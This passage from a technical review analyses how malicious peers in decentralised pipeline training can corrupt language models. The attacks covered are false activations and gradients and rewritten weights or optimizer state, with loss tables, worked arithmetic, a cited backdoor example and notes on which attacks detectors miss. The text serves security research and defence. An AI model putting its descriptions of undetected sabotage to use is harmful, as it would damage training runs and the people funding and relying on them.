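In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues used the forward attack at a rate of 0.5 on four models, including Bloom-7B, the largest model that either group attacked without a defence. Its perplexity rose from 59 to 818 on paper abstracts and from 103 to 3,077 on web pages. With their defence, which repeats computation and bypasses suspect stages, all four models ended with a lower perplexity than their unattacked counterparts on both kinds of text. They attribute this to the bypassing, which may reduce overfitting much as dropout does. They also found that bypassing usually gave a lower training loss than restarting the iteration.

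### A wider comparison

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested many more kinds of false activation and trained their models from scratch. Their main model was a version of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, with about 0.6 billion weights. Each of its 16 layers formed one stage with 8 replicas, and they simulated the resulting 128 workers on data-centre hardware. The first stage and the last two were honest. In each of the other 13 stages, 2 of the 8 workers were malicious. The malicious workers started attacking in groups of six, about a quarter of them at a time. Training lasted 5,000 steps, and every worker behaved honestly for the first 1,000.

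Dolatabadi and colleagues report these losses on held-out text from C4, a large collection of web pages, when nothing checked the messages:

| Activation sent by malicious peers | Validation loss | Equivalent perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.821 | 46 |
| Noise added | 3.892 | 49 |
| All signs flipped | 4.109 | 61 |
| 30% of signs flipped at random | 4.567 | 96 |
| 10% of signs flipped at random | 4.619 | 101 |
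| 1% of signs flipped at random | 4.670 | 107 |
| Stale by 100 steps | 7.675 | 2,150 |
| Matched noise, three settings | 7.675 to 7.682 | 2,150 to 2,170 |
| Random values | 7.778 | 2,390 |
| All ones | 7.778 | 2,390 |
| All zeros | 11.761 | 128,000 |

The order was nearly the same on two other collections of text. Each undefended attack was run only once per collection, without error bars, so small gaps between neighbouring rows may mean little. The harm from added noise is small but probably real, because the loss was between 0.06 and 0.07 above the clean run on all three collections. When two of the defended attacks were repeated with five random seeds, the standard deviation of the final loss was below 0.01.

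### Why the losses differ so much

Dolatabadi and colleagues say attacks differ in strength because activations are far larger than activation gradients and because a false activation reaches more of the network. Both reasons are about the difference between the forward and backward directions, so they don't explain the ranking above. The explanations below are based on how a transformer computes, and neither group tested them.

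**Zeros.** The message is the full residual stream, so a stage that sends zeros erases the text as well as all the earlier processing. Llama 3's layers don't add constants, and normalising zero or multiplying it by a weight gives zero, so the stream stays at zero unless a later peer puts something else into it. From a zero stream, the last stage gives every token the same probability. Guessing uniformly among Llama 3's 128,256 tokens gives a loss of ln 128,256, or about 11.76, which is almost exactly the reported loss. The reported loss was also identical on all three collections of text, as it should be if the text no longer has any influence.

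Zeros also stop later stages from learning, because a zero input makes a layer's weight gradient zero. Suppose stage 2 in the earlier scalar pipeline sends 0 in place of 6. Stages 3 and 4 then compute weight gradients of 0. The error at the output grows from −1 to −4, so the weight gradients at stages 1 and 2 become four times their correct size.

The validation loss closely matches uniform guessing, which suggests that the malicious peers were still sending zeros while the researchers measured it. A model that had only trained badly would be unlikely to guess uniformly when every stage was honest. If the peers did falsify the validation passes, the same weights might do better on honest machines. The losses in the other rows may also have been measured with the attackers active, so the table doesn't cleanly measure lasting damage to the weights.

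Pipelines that compress their messages may respond differently to zeros. In the compression scheme that Dolatabadi and colleagues tested with their detector, the receiving stage unpacks the message and then adds back fixed values for each token and position. Zeros in the compressed part would remove what the earlier stages had worked out, but not the text. (Receivers need to know the tokens to do this, so a middle peer in such a system could see the text, unlike the attacker assumed so far.)

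**Ones, random values, matched noise and stale activations.** All of these end with a loss between 7.67 and 7.78, even though some look far more realistic than others. None of them carries information about the current text, but unlike zeros, they give the later layers nonzero values to multiply. The last stage still has the correct next tokens, so these layers can learn how common each token is and predict those same frequencies every time. A loss near 7.7 is plausible for a model that predicts from token frequencies alone.

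Two other results fit this explanation. In a separate test, malicious peers sent a slowly drifting version of the average of their past messages, which also contained nothing specific to the current text, and the loss was 7.776. In Lu and colleagues' experiments at a rate of 0.7, OPT's perplexity on paper abstracts was 1,383.8 after the forward attack and 1,384.2 after the backward attack. Such different attacks would be unlikely to produce nearly equal perplexities unless both pushed the model into the same simple fallback.

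A stale activation is harmful because the later stages match it with the wrong target tokens. If it came from a recipe while the current micro-batch is a news report, they have to predict the next words of the report from a representation of the recipe. The resulting gradients train them to ignore their input. Gradients from untainted pipelines train them to use it, but in this experiment many of the pipelines were tainted.

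Flipping the sign of every value in a message changes the vector by twice its own length, yet it did much less harm than replacing the message. One possible reason is that a flip destroys no information. Another is that part of the network processes a flipped message almost like the original. Attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens matter, multiplies a query by a key. A full flip reverses the sign of both, so their product stays the same. In Llama 3, the next attention layer therefore gives each token the same importance as before and outputs the exact negative of what it would have output without the flip. The distortion begins in the feed-forward part of the layer, which lacks this symmetry. Because the change is always the same, later layers may learn to use both versions of the signal.

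This doesn't work for random flips, which change some products of queries and keys but not others, in a different pattern for every message. That could explain why flipping 1% of the signs, which changes the message by only about a fifth of its length, raised the loss more than flipping them all. It doesn't explain why flipping 30% did slightly less harm than flipping 1% on all three collections of text.

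The number of attackers may also have made the full flip look milder. If two peers in the same pipeline flip their messages, the second restores the sign of everything the first reversed, and only the contributions from the stages between them end up reversed. Two peers that send zeros don't cancel each other out.

**Added noise.** When malicious peers add noise to their activations, later stages still receive the honest signal, and independent errors partly average out over many tokens and micro-batches. A test on a larger model, with 1.2 billion weights, gave a similar result by accident, because the detector caught none of the peers adding noise. With 3 malicious workers out of 8 in each attacked stage, the loss ended at 3.738, compared with 3.723 in a clean run.

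### Conflicting results for the same attack

A full sign flip raised perplexity by about a third in Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiment, but usually multiplied it by 24 or more in Lu and colleagues' experiment at the higher attack rate. The set-ups differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

Lu and colleagues had only one pipeline, so on an attacked iteration there were no gradients from honest pipelines to dilute the tainted ones. They also fine-tuned finished models at a learning rate of 0.000005, 1/120 of the initial rate in the other experiment, so their models may not have been able to change enough to adapt to the flip. The attack was active in only some iterations, which gave the later layers a less consistent change to learn. GPT-2 and OPT also add constants inside their attention layers, so a flipped input doesn't produce an exactly flipped output there, whereas it does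 in Llama 3.

No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so the mild result for Llama 3 is weak evidence that sign flips are a minor threat elsewhere, particularly late in training or during fine-tuning.

### What a single peer could do

Neither study tested one malicious peer among honest replicas. Lu and colleagues used a single attacker, but every micro-batch had to pass through the stage it controlled. Dolatabadi and colleagues used replicas, but with several attackers. Six active attackers scattered at random over eight pipelines taint 4.4 of them on average, while one attacker would taint one. A lone peer would therefore probably do less harm than the table of losses suggests. Scaling those losses down in proportion would be a guess, though, because nobody has shown that harm is proportional to the share of tainted pipelines.

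The main runs were also short, at 5,000 steps of about 98,000 tokens each. That is roughly 0.5 billion tokens, or less than one per weight, while Pluralis-8B trained on nearly 60 per weight. Longer training could make the same false activation more harmful, because honest errors shrink, but it also gives the network more time to adapt to a consistent falsification and to recover from one that stops.

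Dolatabadi and colleagues ran the test most like an internet run, using SWARM, the system that picks a new route for each micro-batch. They trained the 0.6-billion-weight model on 128 rented cloud machines, made 3 of every 8 workers malicious in most stages, and had about 15% of those attack at the same time. Without checks, training broke down, so changing routes alone did not protect it. But the attackers sent both false activations and false gradients, so it is impossible to tell how much of the damage the activations caused.

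## False gradients sent backward

In the backward pass, a stage peer sends a weight gradient to the all-reduce and an activation gradient to the previous stage. It can falsify either one and send the other honestly. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) notes that many methods for saving bandwidth handle only weight gradients, which is insufficient when machines also exchange activations and their gradients.

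Replicas can compare a weight gradient with others computed for the same weights. A peer that receives an activation gradient has only one copy, specific to one micro-batch, and so has nothing to compare it with. To recompute it, a checker would need the sender's weights, the sender's input and the gradient the sender received from the next stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues exclude false weight gradients sent in the all-reduce from their threat model because earlier defences address them, so their gradient attacks falsify only the activation gradient.

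A peer that attacks only in the backward pass leaves that step's loss normal, because it runs the forward pass honestly and the last stage computes the loss before the peer sends a false gradient. The peer can also submit a correct gradient for its own weights to the all-reduce. Every earlier stage in that pipeline still computes its weight gradient from the false one, and the resulting updates affect the loss only from the next step onwards. Because each update is small, a mild attack could look like a period of slow progress in training.

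### The same falsifications in both directions

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested each kind of false message in both directions, with the same 128 simulated workers. Without an attack, the loss on held-out C4 text was 3.821. With attackers and no checks, it was:

| False message | Sent backward | Sent forward |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added | 10.813 | 3.892 |
| All ones | 10.630 | 7.778 |
| Stale by 100 steps | 10.157 | 7.675 |
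| Random values | 9.595 | 7.778 |
| Drifting average of past messages | 7.777 | 7.776 |
| Matched noise, three settings | 4.174 to 4.218 | 7.675 to 7.682 |
| 10% of signs flipped at random | 3.994 | 4.619 |
| 1% of signs flipped at random | 3.982 | 4.670 |
| All zeros | 3.942 | 11.761 |
| 30% of signs flipped at random | 3.933 | 4.567 |
| All signs flipped | 3.893 | 4.109 |

Adding noise did more harm than any other attack in the backward direction, where it raised perplexity from 46 to about 50,000, but it did the least harm in the forward direction. Sending zeros did the most harm in the forward direction and little in the backward direction. On the other two text datasets, the same four gradient attacks raised the loss above 9, while the other attacks in the main set left it below 4.25.

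On C4 and FineWeb, the detector caught none of the peers that flipped gradient signs, so the runs with the detector on are close to repeats of the undefended ones and give a rough measure of how repeatable the milder results are. The paired losses differ by at most 0.012 on C4 and 0.025 on FineWeb. The 0.07 increase from a full sign flip is therefore probably real, but the difference between zeros and 30% sign flips is too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

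Without a defense, the losses under these sign flips correspond to a perplexity 7% to 19% higher than in the clean run. Dolatabadi and colleagues call the effect of attacks that escape detection negligible. This increase is small compared with a collapse, but it would matter to anyone paying for the training.

The two columns measure slightly different things. Validation has no backward pass for a false gradient to interfere with, so the losses in the backward column reflect lasting damage to the weights. The losses in the forward column may also reflect false activations sent during validation.

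### Relative size

One of the two reasons Dolatabadi and colleagues give for the difference between directions is that activations are orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients, so an attacker can make larger changes to them. This doesn't explain why added noise, ones, random values and stale messages all did more harm as gradients.

For the first three of these, size does matter, but in the opposite way. What counts is how large the false part is compared with the honest message, and a change of fixed size is relatively much larger when the honest values are tiny. Take the noise (0.6, −0.3, −0.5, 0.2), which is typical of a distribution with a variance of 1, and add it to an activation and to a gradient whose values are around 0.0001:

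| | Honest message | With the noise added |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (4, −1, 2, 3) | (4.6, −1.3, 1.5, 3.2) |
| Activation gradient | (0.0001, −0.0002, 0.0001, 0.0003) | (0.6001, −0.3002, −0.4999, 0.2003) |

Noise with a standard deviation of 1 leaves an activation resembling the original but turns a gradient into almost pure noise, because it is 10,000 times larger than a gradient value of 0.0001. Averaging over tokens shrinks independent noise by a factor equal to the square root of their number. Each step in these experiments covered about 98,000 tokens, so the factor is about 314. Even if every token's honest gradient pointed the same way, the averaged noise would still be about 32 times larger than the signal. It would take 100 million tokens to make them equal.

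The value 0.0001 is only an illustration, and real gradients may be smaller. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that the running averages of gradients kept by different trainers varied by only about 0.0000001, but an average can be much smaller than the individual messages that go into it.

The detection results support the explanation based on relative size. When peers added noise to gradients in the main experiment on C4, the detector banned them in the first step of the attack, which it does only for deviations about 100 times beyond its threshold. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it caught none of the peers that added noise, and the loss ended at 3.805, compared with 3.723 in a clean run. It did immediately catch peers in the same model that sent random values with a variance of 1. The added noise must therefore have been much smaller in this model than in the main experiment, and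 so was the damage.

### Reach

Their second reason is that a false activation affects more stages than a false gradient does. In the main experiment, malicious workers occupied stages 2 to 14 of 16. A false gradient from one of those stages distorts the weight gradients of seven earlier stages on average, while a false activation distorts those of all 16.

This fits the results for attacks that keep a message near its normal size, such as sign flips and matched noise, which all did more harm when sent forward. But matched noise raised the loss by about 3.9 when sent forward and 0.4 when sent backward, and affecting about twice as many stages doesn't obviously explain a gap that large. It may matter more that a false activation replaces the information the model needs to predict the current text. A false gradient leaves that information intact and changes only what the earlier stages learn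 from it.

Neither reason explains why stale gradients did far more harm than matched noise, which is also unrelated to the current text. Stale gradients are real gradients from 100 steps earlier, so their size should be roughly normal, and they reach fewer stages than stale activations do.

One possible explanation is that stale gradients agree with one another. Part of a gradient is common to most text, such as a push to make certain outputs larger. If that push arrives 100 steps late, it continues long after the weights have passed the right value, and the correction comes another 100 steps late. In the simplest case, a single weight x has its best value at 0, and each step subtracts a times the value that x had k steps earlier:

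x(t+1) = x(t) − a · x(t−k)

The weight settles only if a is below 2 sin(π / (4k + 2)). This limit is 2 with no delay (k = 0) but about 0.016 with a delay of 100 steps, so a step size that is safe with fresh gradients can cause growing oscillations with stale ones. The formula only illustrates how delay can cause instability, because in the experiment honest pipelines also supplied fresh gradients and the optimizer was more complicated. The size of the stale gradients may also have played a part. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the detector banned their senders in the first step, which suggests that the messages were highly abnormal in some way.

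Late gradients do less harm when a schedule determines the delay. Snewin and Ajanthan report that asynchronous pipeline training with honest peers can outperform synchronous training when it uses a version of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method adapted to stale gradients. When a malicious peer replays old gradients, the receiving stage doesn't know the delay, so it can't correct for it.

### What Adam does to a false gradient

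Dolatabadi and colleagues trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Leaving that shrinkage aside, each weight moves by

step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where m and v are Adam's running averages of the weight's gradients and of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes 10,000 times larger, m and √v both grow by the same factor and the step stays almost the same. Adam therefore prevents a huge false gradient from causing an equally huge update, but it doesn't correct the direction.

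Normal-sized steps in random directions can still ruin a stage. A weight that takes 4,000 independent random steps of 0.0006, the peak learning rate in these experiments, typically ends up about 0.0006 × √4,000 = 0.038 from where it started. Language models often start training with weights of around 0.02. The falling learning rate would reduce this drift, but the drift would still be large enough to overwrite much of what the earlier stages had learned.

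Adam can also prolong the effect of one oversized gradient. Suppose a weight's gradients normally have size 1 and a single false one has size 10,000. With the common setting in which v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, v jumps to about 100,000. The next normal gradients produce steps about 316 times smaller than usual, and the false gradient's contribution to v takes about 11,500 steps to fall back to 1. If v keeps only 95% at each step, which is also common in language-model training, the same decay takes about 300 steps.

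### Clipping before or after the average

Gradient clipping keeps v from jumping so high. It scales the whole gradient down if its length, or norm, exceeds a limit, which was 1.0 in all but one of the models that Dolatabadi and colleagues trained. But like Adam, clipping leaves the gradient's direction unchanged.

Honest replicas help more if gradients are clipped before the all-reduce than after it. Suppose seven replicas of an early stage have honest gradients with a norm of 1, all pointing the same way, and one has a tainted gradient with a norm of 10,000. If the stage averages the gradients and then clips the result, the honest ones contribute less than a thousandth of it. If each replica first clips its own gradient to a norm of 1, the tainted one contributes an eighth. A lone malicious peer that sends an oversized gradient could therefore misdirect the whole stage only if the stage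 averages before clipping.

Agora should give similar protection, because its replicas average weights instead of gradients. A false gradient can spoil the step of the peer that used it, but Adam limits how far that step moves the weights before the replicas average them. Changing routes weaken this protection because they bring a malicious peer's messages to many upstream peers. Suppose one of 16 replicas at a stage is malicious, routing is even, and each upstream peer combines 16 micro-batches before a step. About 64% of those steps would then include at least one false gradient, and a large enough one would outweigh the other 15.

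A peer can reject or shrink an activation gradient that is thousands of times larger than usual, and it doesn't need the sender's weights to do so. This limit doesn't stop stale or sign-flipped gradients of normal size.

### One norm for the whole model

Some training systems calculate a single norm for the whole model and scale all the stages by the same factor. With p stages, this norm is

N = √(n₁² + n₂² + … + n_p²)

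where n₁ is the norm of stage 1's weight gradient, and so on. Suppose four stages each have a norm of 0.4. N is 0.8, below the limit of 1, so nothing changes. If a false gradient raises stage 1's norm to 4,000, N also becomes about 4,000 and every stage scales its gradient down by that factor. Stages 3 and 4 may have computed their gradients correctly, but the norms of those gradients fall from 0.4 to 0.0001.

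With whole-model clipping, false gradients sent backward can also affect later stages in the same step. No machine in a pipeline holds all the weights, so each stage has to report its own gradient norm. A malicious peer that reports its stage's norm could achieve the same effect by overstating it, without falsifying any gradient.

Adam would offset some of this. If every gradient stays 4,000 times too small, v eventually shrinks too and the steps recover, though not fully if the gradients become as small as ε, which was 0.00000001 for the main model. A gradient with a norm of 0.8, spread evenly over that model's 574 million weights, is about 0.00003 per weight. Dividing that by 4,000 gives a value slightly below ε, which roughly halves Adam's step. If the false norms occur only occasionally, v stays close to its normal size, and the later stages learn almost nothing from the affected steps.

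It is unclear whether internet training systems clip this way. A shared norm would make peers wait for a number from every other stage. That would fit poorly with SWARM, where each stage updates once it has accumulated enough gradients, and with Agora, where each replica takes its own steps. Clipping within each stage or peer would be simpler.

Dolatabadi and colleagues don't state whether their limit applied to each stage or to the whole model, which affects how to interpret the losses above 9. The later stages in those runs received correct gradients and should at least have been able to learn how common each token is, which gives a loss of about 7.7. A norm shared across the whole model could have slowed their learning, or the earlier stages' outputs could have kept changing too quickly for them to adapt. The published losses don't show which of these happened, so the worst results might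 be milder in a system that clips each stage separately.

### Zeros and reversed gradients

If a malicious peer sends zeros backward, each earlier stage multiplies them by its own derivatives, so its weight gradient and the gradient it passes back are also zero. In that pipeline, only the malicious stage and the stages after it still learn from the micro-batch.

Replicas in other pipelines partly make up for this. If one of eight replicas sends a zero weight gradient to the all-reduce, the average keeps its direction but shrinks by an eighth, assuming that the honest gradients agree. Adam largely restores the size, but the earlier stages still lose the information in an eighth of the batch. More generally, when a fraction q of the pipelines is affected, the average is 1 − q times the honest one.

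Fully sign-flipped gradients subtract from the honest ones, so if a fraction q of the pipelines is affected, the average gradient is scaled by 1 − 2q. With one of eight pipelines affected, the average keeps its direction and three quarters of its honest size. Its direction reverses only when more than half of the pipelines' gradients are flipped.

This arithmetic helps explain why both attacks were mild, but not why sign flips did slightly less harm than zeros on all three text datasets, when they should have done more. It also can't explain why flipping only 1% of the signs did more harm than sending zeros, since the resulting gradient still points in almost exactly the same direction as the honest one. All workers were honest for the first 1,000 steps, so the early stages may already have learned enough for the later ones to compensate for poor updates.

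The detector also missed the reversed gradients on all three collections, probably because it compares each gradient with a running average in which gradients from different text largely cancel out. A gradient and its exact opposite can then be about equally far from that average. Activations have a more stable average, so their reversal is easier to detect.

Dolatabadi and colleagues did not replace tainted gradients with zeros in their fixed grid, because zeros would stall training in the affected pipeline. In SWARM, they found that replacing them with zeros made training more stable. SWARM's routes change, so no group of early-stage peers depends permanently on the same malicious neighbour.

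With only one pipeline, q is 1 whenever the peer attacks, and the factors become 0 if it sends zeros and −1 if it flips the sign. A peer that sends zeros on 30% of steps removes 30% of the earlier stages' training signal. If it sends zeros on every step, those stages stop learning while the later ones continue to train on their outputs. This might do little harm during fine-tuning, because the early layers are already useful. Early in training from scratch, it could leave those layers close to their random starting state.

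Even then, the weights would keep changing. Adam's running average m would move them for a few more steps, and AdamW would continue to shrink them. With a typical weight decay of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0006, they would lose about 21% of their size over 4,000 steps.

In a run with only one pipeline, a sign flip makes the earlier stages update in the direction that raises the loss, and there are no honest gradients from other pipelines to offset it. The attack's mild effect in the eight-pipeline experiment is therefore not evidence that a one-pipeline run is safe.

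## Rewriting the weights and optimizer state a peer holds

In state corruption, a peer's owner changes the weights the peer holds and then follows the protocol. Every message agrees with those weights, and the fault lies in how they got their values. In message corruption, by contrast, a peer sends something that its own weights would not have produced. If stage 2 of the scalar pipeline holds the weight 3, receives 2 and sends −6, anyone who knows the weight and the input can find the fault by multiplying them.

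Suppose the owner changes stage 2's weight from 3 to 3.3. The four stages now output 2, 6.6, 3.3 and 3.3, so the error is −0.7 and the loss is 0.245. The loss falls from 0.5 only because the target is 4; changing the weight to 2.7 would have raised it to 0.845. In the backward pass, stage 2 receives −0.35, multiplies it by 3.3 and sends −1.155 to stage 1. This is the correct gradient for a pipeline with the weights 2, 3.3, 0.5 and 1, whereas the −6 that stage 2 sent in the earlier example didn't fit any version of the pipeline.

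Optimizer state is even less visible, because a peer doesn't use it to compute boundary messages. Changing it has no effect until the next update, when the peer computes the wrong step from a correct gradient.

### What a checker needs

A checker that uses the input and weight reported by stage 2 computes 2 × 3.3 = 6.6, which matches the message. Finding the fault requires the correct weight, 3, which could come from an independent copy of the weights or from a verified record of their updates.

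An honest replica of the same stage has such a copy. With the weight 3, it computes 6 where the suspect sent 6.6. Comparing stored weights alone isn't enough, since a peer could show the right weights and compute with different ones. Recomputing one of its messages from the weights it showed would expose the difference.

Lu and colleagues propose a defence in which each stage keeps a copy of the previous stage's layers. A stage that updates this copy from its own calculations will notice a rewrite, but if it refreshes the copy from the suspect peer, it will copy the rewrite too.

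A verified record would contain the agreed starting weights, every gradient applied since then and the optimizer's settings, so that a checker could repeat the updates. Such a record is easiest to keep in SWARM. Ryabinin and colleagues explain that peers may process different numbers of examples but all use the same averaged gradient, so one record covers the whole stage. In Agora, each replica updates its weights with its own gradients, so a checker would need a separate record for each machine. The checker could also use the record to clear an honest peer whose weights tainted gradients had moved in the wrong direction, since that peer had applied the update rule correctly.

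Dolatabadi and colleagues call checkpoint-based verification, which checks saved copies of a worker's state, ineffective against their attacks. Those attacks falsify messages, which a peer can do while keeping flawless checkpoints. Rewriting the weights or optimizer state, however, puts the fault in the saved state. Their detector compares messages with a running average, so it would detect a rewrite only through the rewrite's effect on those messages. None of the attacks they tested changes a peer's weights or optimizer state, so their detection rates don't measure how often the detector would catch a rewrite.

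### Changing Adam's running averages

For a gradient g, Adam first updates m, its running average of gradients, and v, its running average of their squares:

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

The weight's step is the learning rate times m / (√v + ε). The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set the fraction of the old averages m and v, respectively, that Adam keeps at each step. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, but this correction becomes negligible later in training. The documentation for holocron, an open-source library, gives default decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 for LAMB, an Adam variant that keeps the same two averages.

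Suppose a weight's honest gradient stays at 1, so that m and v are both 1, and the owner raises v to 100. Its square root is now 10, so the weight moves at about a tenth of its normal speed. After n more steps,

v = 1 + 99 · β₂ⁿ

The excess, 99 · β₂ⁿ, falls below the honest value of 1 after about 90 steps if β₂ is 0.95 and about 4,600 steps if it is 0.999. At that point v is still about 2, so the weight moves at 71% of its normal speed.

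| Steps after the change | Step size, β₂ = 0.95 | Step size, β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% of normal | 10% of normal |
| 50 | 34% | 10% |
| 90 | 71% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 16% |
| 4,600 | 100% | 71% |

Over the whole recovery, the weight loses about 66 normal steps' worth of movement at the faster decay and about 3,400 at the slower one. Losing 3,400 steps would waste most of a 5,000-step run but only about 7% of a 50,000-step run. If the learning rate falls during training, an early loss matters more because later steps are too small to make up for it.

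Lowering v has the opposite effect. If the owner divides it by 100 and β₂ is 0.999, the next step is about 9.5 times its normal size, and after 100 steps the step size is still about three times normal. With β₂ at 0.95, the next step is about four times its normal size, and the effect is almost gone after 50 steps. Gradient clipping doesn't prevent this, because it limits gradients before they reach Adam, and these gradients are unaltered.

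Changes to m fade faster but can move the weights further. If the owner multiplies m by 100 and β₁ is 0.9, the excess falls below the correct value after 44 steps. Before the excess disappears, it moves the weight about 890 normal steps too far. At a learning rate of 0.0006, that is a distance of 0.53, while the model's weights may have started at around 0.02. Reversing the sign of m has a much smaller effect, because m regains its correct sign after seven steps and the weight loses only 18 steps' worth of movement.

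Real gradients fluctuate, and they change as the weights move, so these distances are only a guide. The effect also depends on the optimizer. Ryabinin and colleagues trained their main model with LAMB (β₂ = 0.95), which rescales each layer's whole update in proportion to the size of that layer's weights. If an owner raises v a hundredfold for every weight in a layer, this rescaling cancels most of the slowdown. Raising v for only some of the weights would still make those weights move less and the rest of the layer move more.

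### Changing the weights themselves

A change to Adam's averages fades as new gradients come in, but a change to a weight lasts until weight decay or later gradients undo it. With a weight decay of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0006, AdamW's weight decay alone would take about 11,600 steps to halve the change. Gradients move the weights towards a lower loss, which may not mean returning to their old values.

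In the scalar pipeline, the loss depends only on the product of the four weights, which should be 4. Training with very small steps from the original weights and from the rewritten ones ends in different places:

| Stage | Final weight, honest start | Final weight, stage 2 changed to 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 3.31 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

Both pipelines output 4 and have a loss of zero. Stage 2's rewritten weight has moved slightly further from 3, and the honest stages have adapted to it. A real model has many more examples to fit, and training on them works against some rewrites, but many combinations of its weights give almost the same loss.

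This makes repairs harder. If the project discovers the rewrite and gives stage 2 its honest final weight of 3.02, the pipeline outputs about 3.65, because the other stages have adapted to 3.31. To undo the rewrite completely, the project would have to restore every stage from a checkpoint saved before it and repeat the training since then.

### When a stage has only one peer

If each stage has one peer, the final model is the peers' weights joined in order. A weight that a malicious peer rewrites therefore ends up in the final model unless later training changes it. Optimizer state is usually not released with the model, so changing it can do harm only if training continues.

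In pipeline-parallel training, no other machine needs to hold a peer's stage weights, so there may be no independent copy to check them against. A loss curve can't replace that copy because it can miss tampering. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuning experiment in which a middle-stage peer changed its own weights to plant a backdoor, with almost no effect on the validation loss.

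A peer can also corrupt its state by never updating its weights. Calculating weight gradients takes roughly a third of the arithmetic in an ordinary training step. A peer could skip that work and still send boundary messages that matched its unchanged weights. The other stages would adapt to the frozen stage, and the finished model would contain layers that had learned nothing during the run.

### When a stage has replicas

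If 16 replicas run stage 2 and one malicious peer changes its copy of the weight from 3 to 3.3, the other 15 still hold 3. The change affects them indirectly, through the peer's boundary messages and its contribution to the all-reduce. In the scalar example, the peer submits a weight gradient of −0.7 instead of −1, which changes the stage's average from −1 to about −0.98.

The weights of SWARM's replicas stay identical only if they start out identical. Ryabinin and colleagues call them identical by construction because every replica applies the same averaged gradient, but two replicas with weights of 3 and 3.3 remain 0.3 apart after the same update. Gradient averaging therefore neither spreads a rewrite of one replica's weights to the others nor removes it.

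Rewritten state reaches other machines if the system averages weights, saves a checkpoint from the malicious peer or lets newcomers copy from it. The table shows each case, leaving out the ordinary training updates:

| What the system does | Weight at the 15 honest replicas | Where else the rewrite goes |
|---|---|---|
| Averages gradients only | 3 | Nowhere |
| Averages all 16 weights once | 3.019 | Nowhere |
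| Saves the malicious peer's weights | 3 | 3.3 in the checkpoint |
| Lets a newcomer copy the malicious peer | 3 | 3.3 at the newcomer |

**Averaging weights.** SWARM runs on hivemind, an open-source library for training with machines that may join or leave during a run. Hivemind's optimizer averages gradients and, by default, also averages the model weights after every global step. This corrects differences that build up between honest replicas, for example when a network failure makes one miss a round. In a SWARM run that kept this default, averaging would also spread a malicious peer's rewrite to the other replicas in diluted form. An equal average over 16 replicas passes on a sixteenth of the change, and the malicious peer could add the same amount again after each round. Its share could also exceed a sixteenth, because hivemind's documentation says that peers can count by different amounts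 in the average and requires only that these factors be positive.

Agora averages only a slice of the weights at a time, so a rewrite of the whole stage would take at least 400 steps to reach the other replicas.

By default, hivemind doesn't average optimizer statistics, so a hundredfold increase in v would stay on the owner's machine, which would contribute weights that had barely moved. With 15 honest replicas moving normally, the averaged weights would still move at about 94% of their usual speed. If a project also averaged v, one value of 100 among fifteen values of 1 would raise everyone's v to about 7.2, and every replica would move at about 37% of its normal speed.

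**Copying state.** Newcomers to a SWARM stage and stragglers that have missed an update copy weights and optimizer statistics from peers already there. In hivemind's averaging module, a newcomer downloads the whole state from one peer, so averaging does not dilute a malicious peer's changes. The download can include a changed v or m, which averaging would not normally pass on. Peers advertise themselves as donors, and newcomers prefer those with the highest sharing priority, but the module's description includes no check that the state is correct.

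Turnover could give a malicious peer regular chances to use this route. Pluralis-8B had 669 arrivals, or about 134 for each of the five stages open to outsiders. If each newcomer had copied from one of 16 replicas at random, about eight would have copied from any given peer in their stage. This only illustrates the scale, since Agora's weight averaging would also have diluted the copies.

In a system that averages only gradients, a newcomer that receives rewritten weights can pass them on to the next newcomer. A comparison with other replicas would flag such a newcomer even though it follows the protocol honestly, and banning the original culprit would not repair its weights. If the malicious peer stayed indefinitely while newcomers gradually replaced every honest replica, each copying its state from a randomly chosen donor, the whole stage would eventually hold the rewritten state. Permanent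 honest machines would prevent this. With four of them and one permanent malicious peer, about a fifth of the replicas that come and go would hold the rewritten state in the long run.

Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend at least one trusted worker per stage, mainly to start training safely and keep it going if volunteers leave. In their example, a model has 40 stages with eight replicas each, and the project owner runs one replica of every stage. These trusted replicas could also provide checkpoints, supply state to newcomers and give a checker the independent copy it needs. That copy would be most useful in SWARM, where honest replicas should match apart from small rounding differences. In Agora, honest replicas drift apart between averaging rounds, so a checker would have to allow for some difference.

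### Evidence from hardware faults

Research on faulty processors offers some evidence of what happens when a machine's state goes wrong during training. Ma and colleagues cite a 2023 study by He and Li for the point that a faulty machine can corrupt training outputs and change the path of optimisation. Their own experiments are the closest parallel to the scalar example. During training, a faulty machine's loss stayed similar to a healthy machine's, but its weights drifted away from the healthy machine's weights. They interpret this as the models settling into different optima.

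Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao found that faults could also cause visible failures. Some produced invalid values that spread through later calculations, and others caused short spikes in the gradient norm or in the scores that attention uses to weigh tokens. Their remedy, recomputing the latest step, works only if the step began from uncorrupted weights. If the peer that holds the weights has rewritten them, recomputing the step uses the same altered weights and gives the same answer.

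The protection Xia and colleagues developed has a similar limit. It recomputes the vulnerable query and key calculations, monitors how much the residual stream grows, and rescales gradients according to their exponents. An exponent is the part of a stored number that sets its order of magnitude. Under both sparse and dense fault injection, the protection kept training close to a fault-free run and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. But if a peer has rewritten a weight, recomputing a query with that weight gives the same result again. The other two measures might detect a rewrite that produced unusual magnitudes, but not one that kept them normal.

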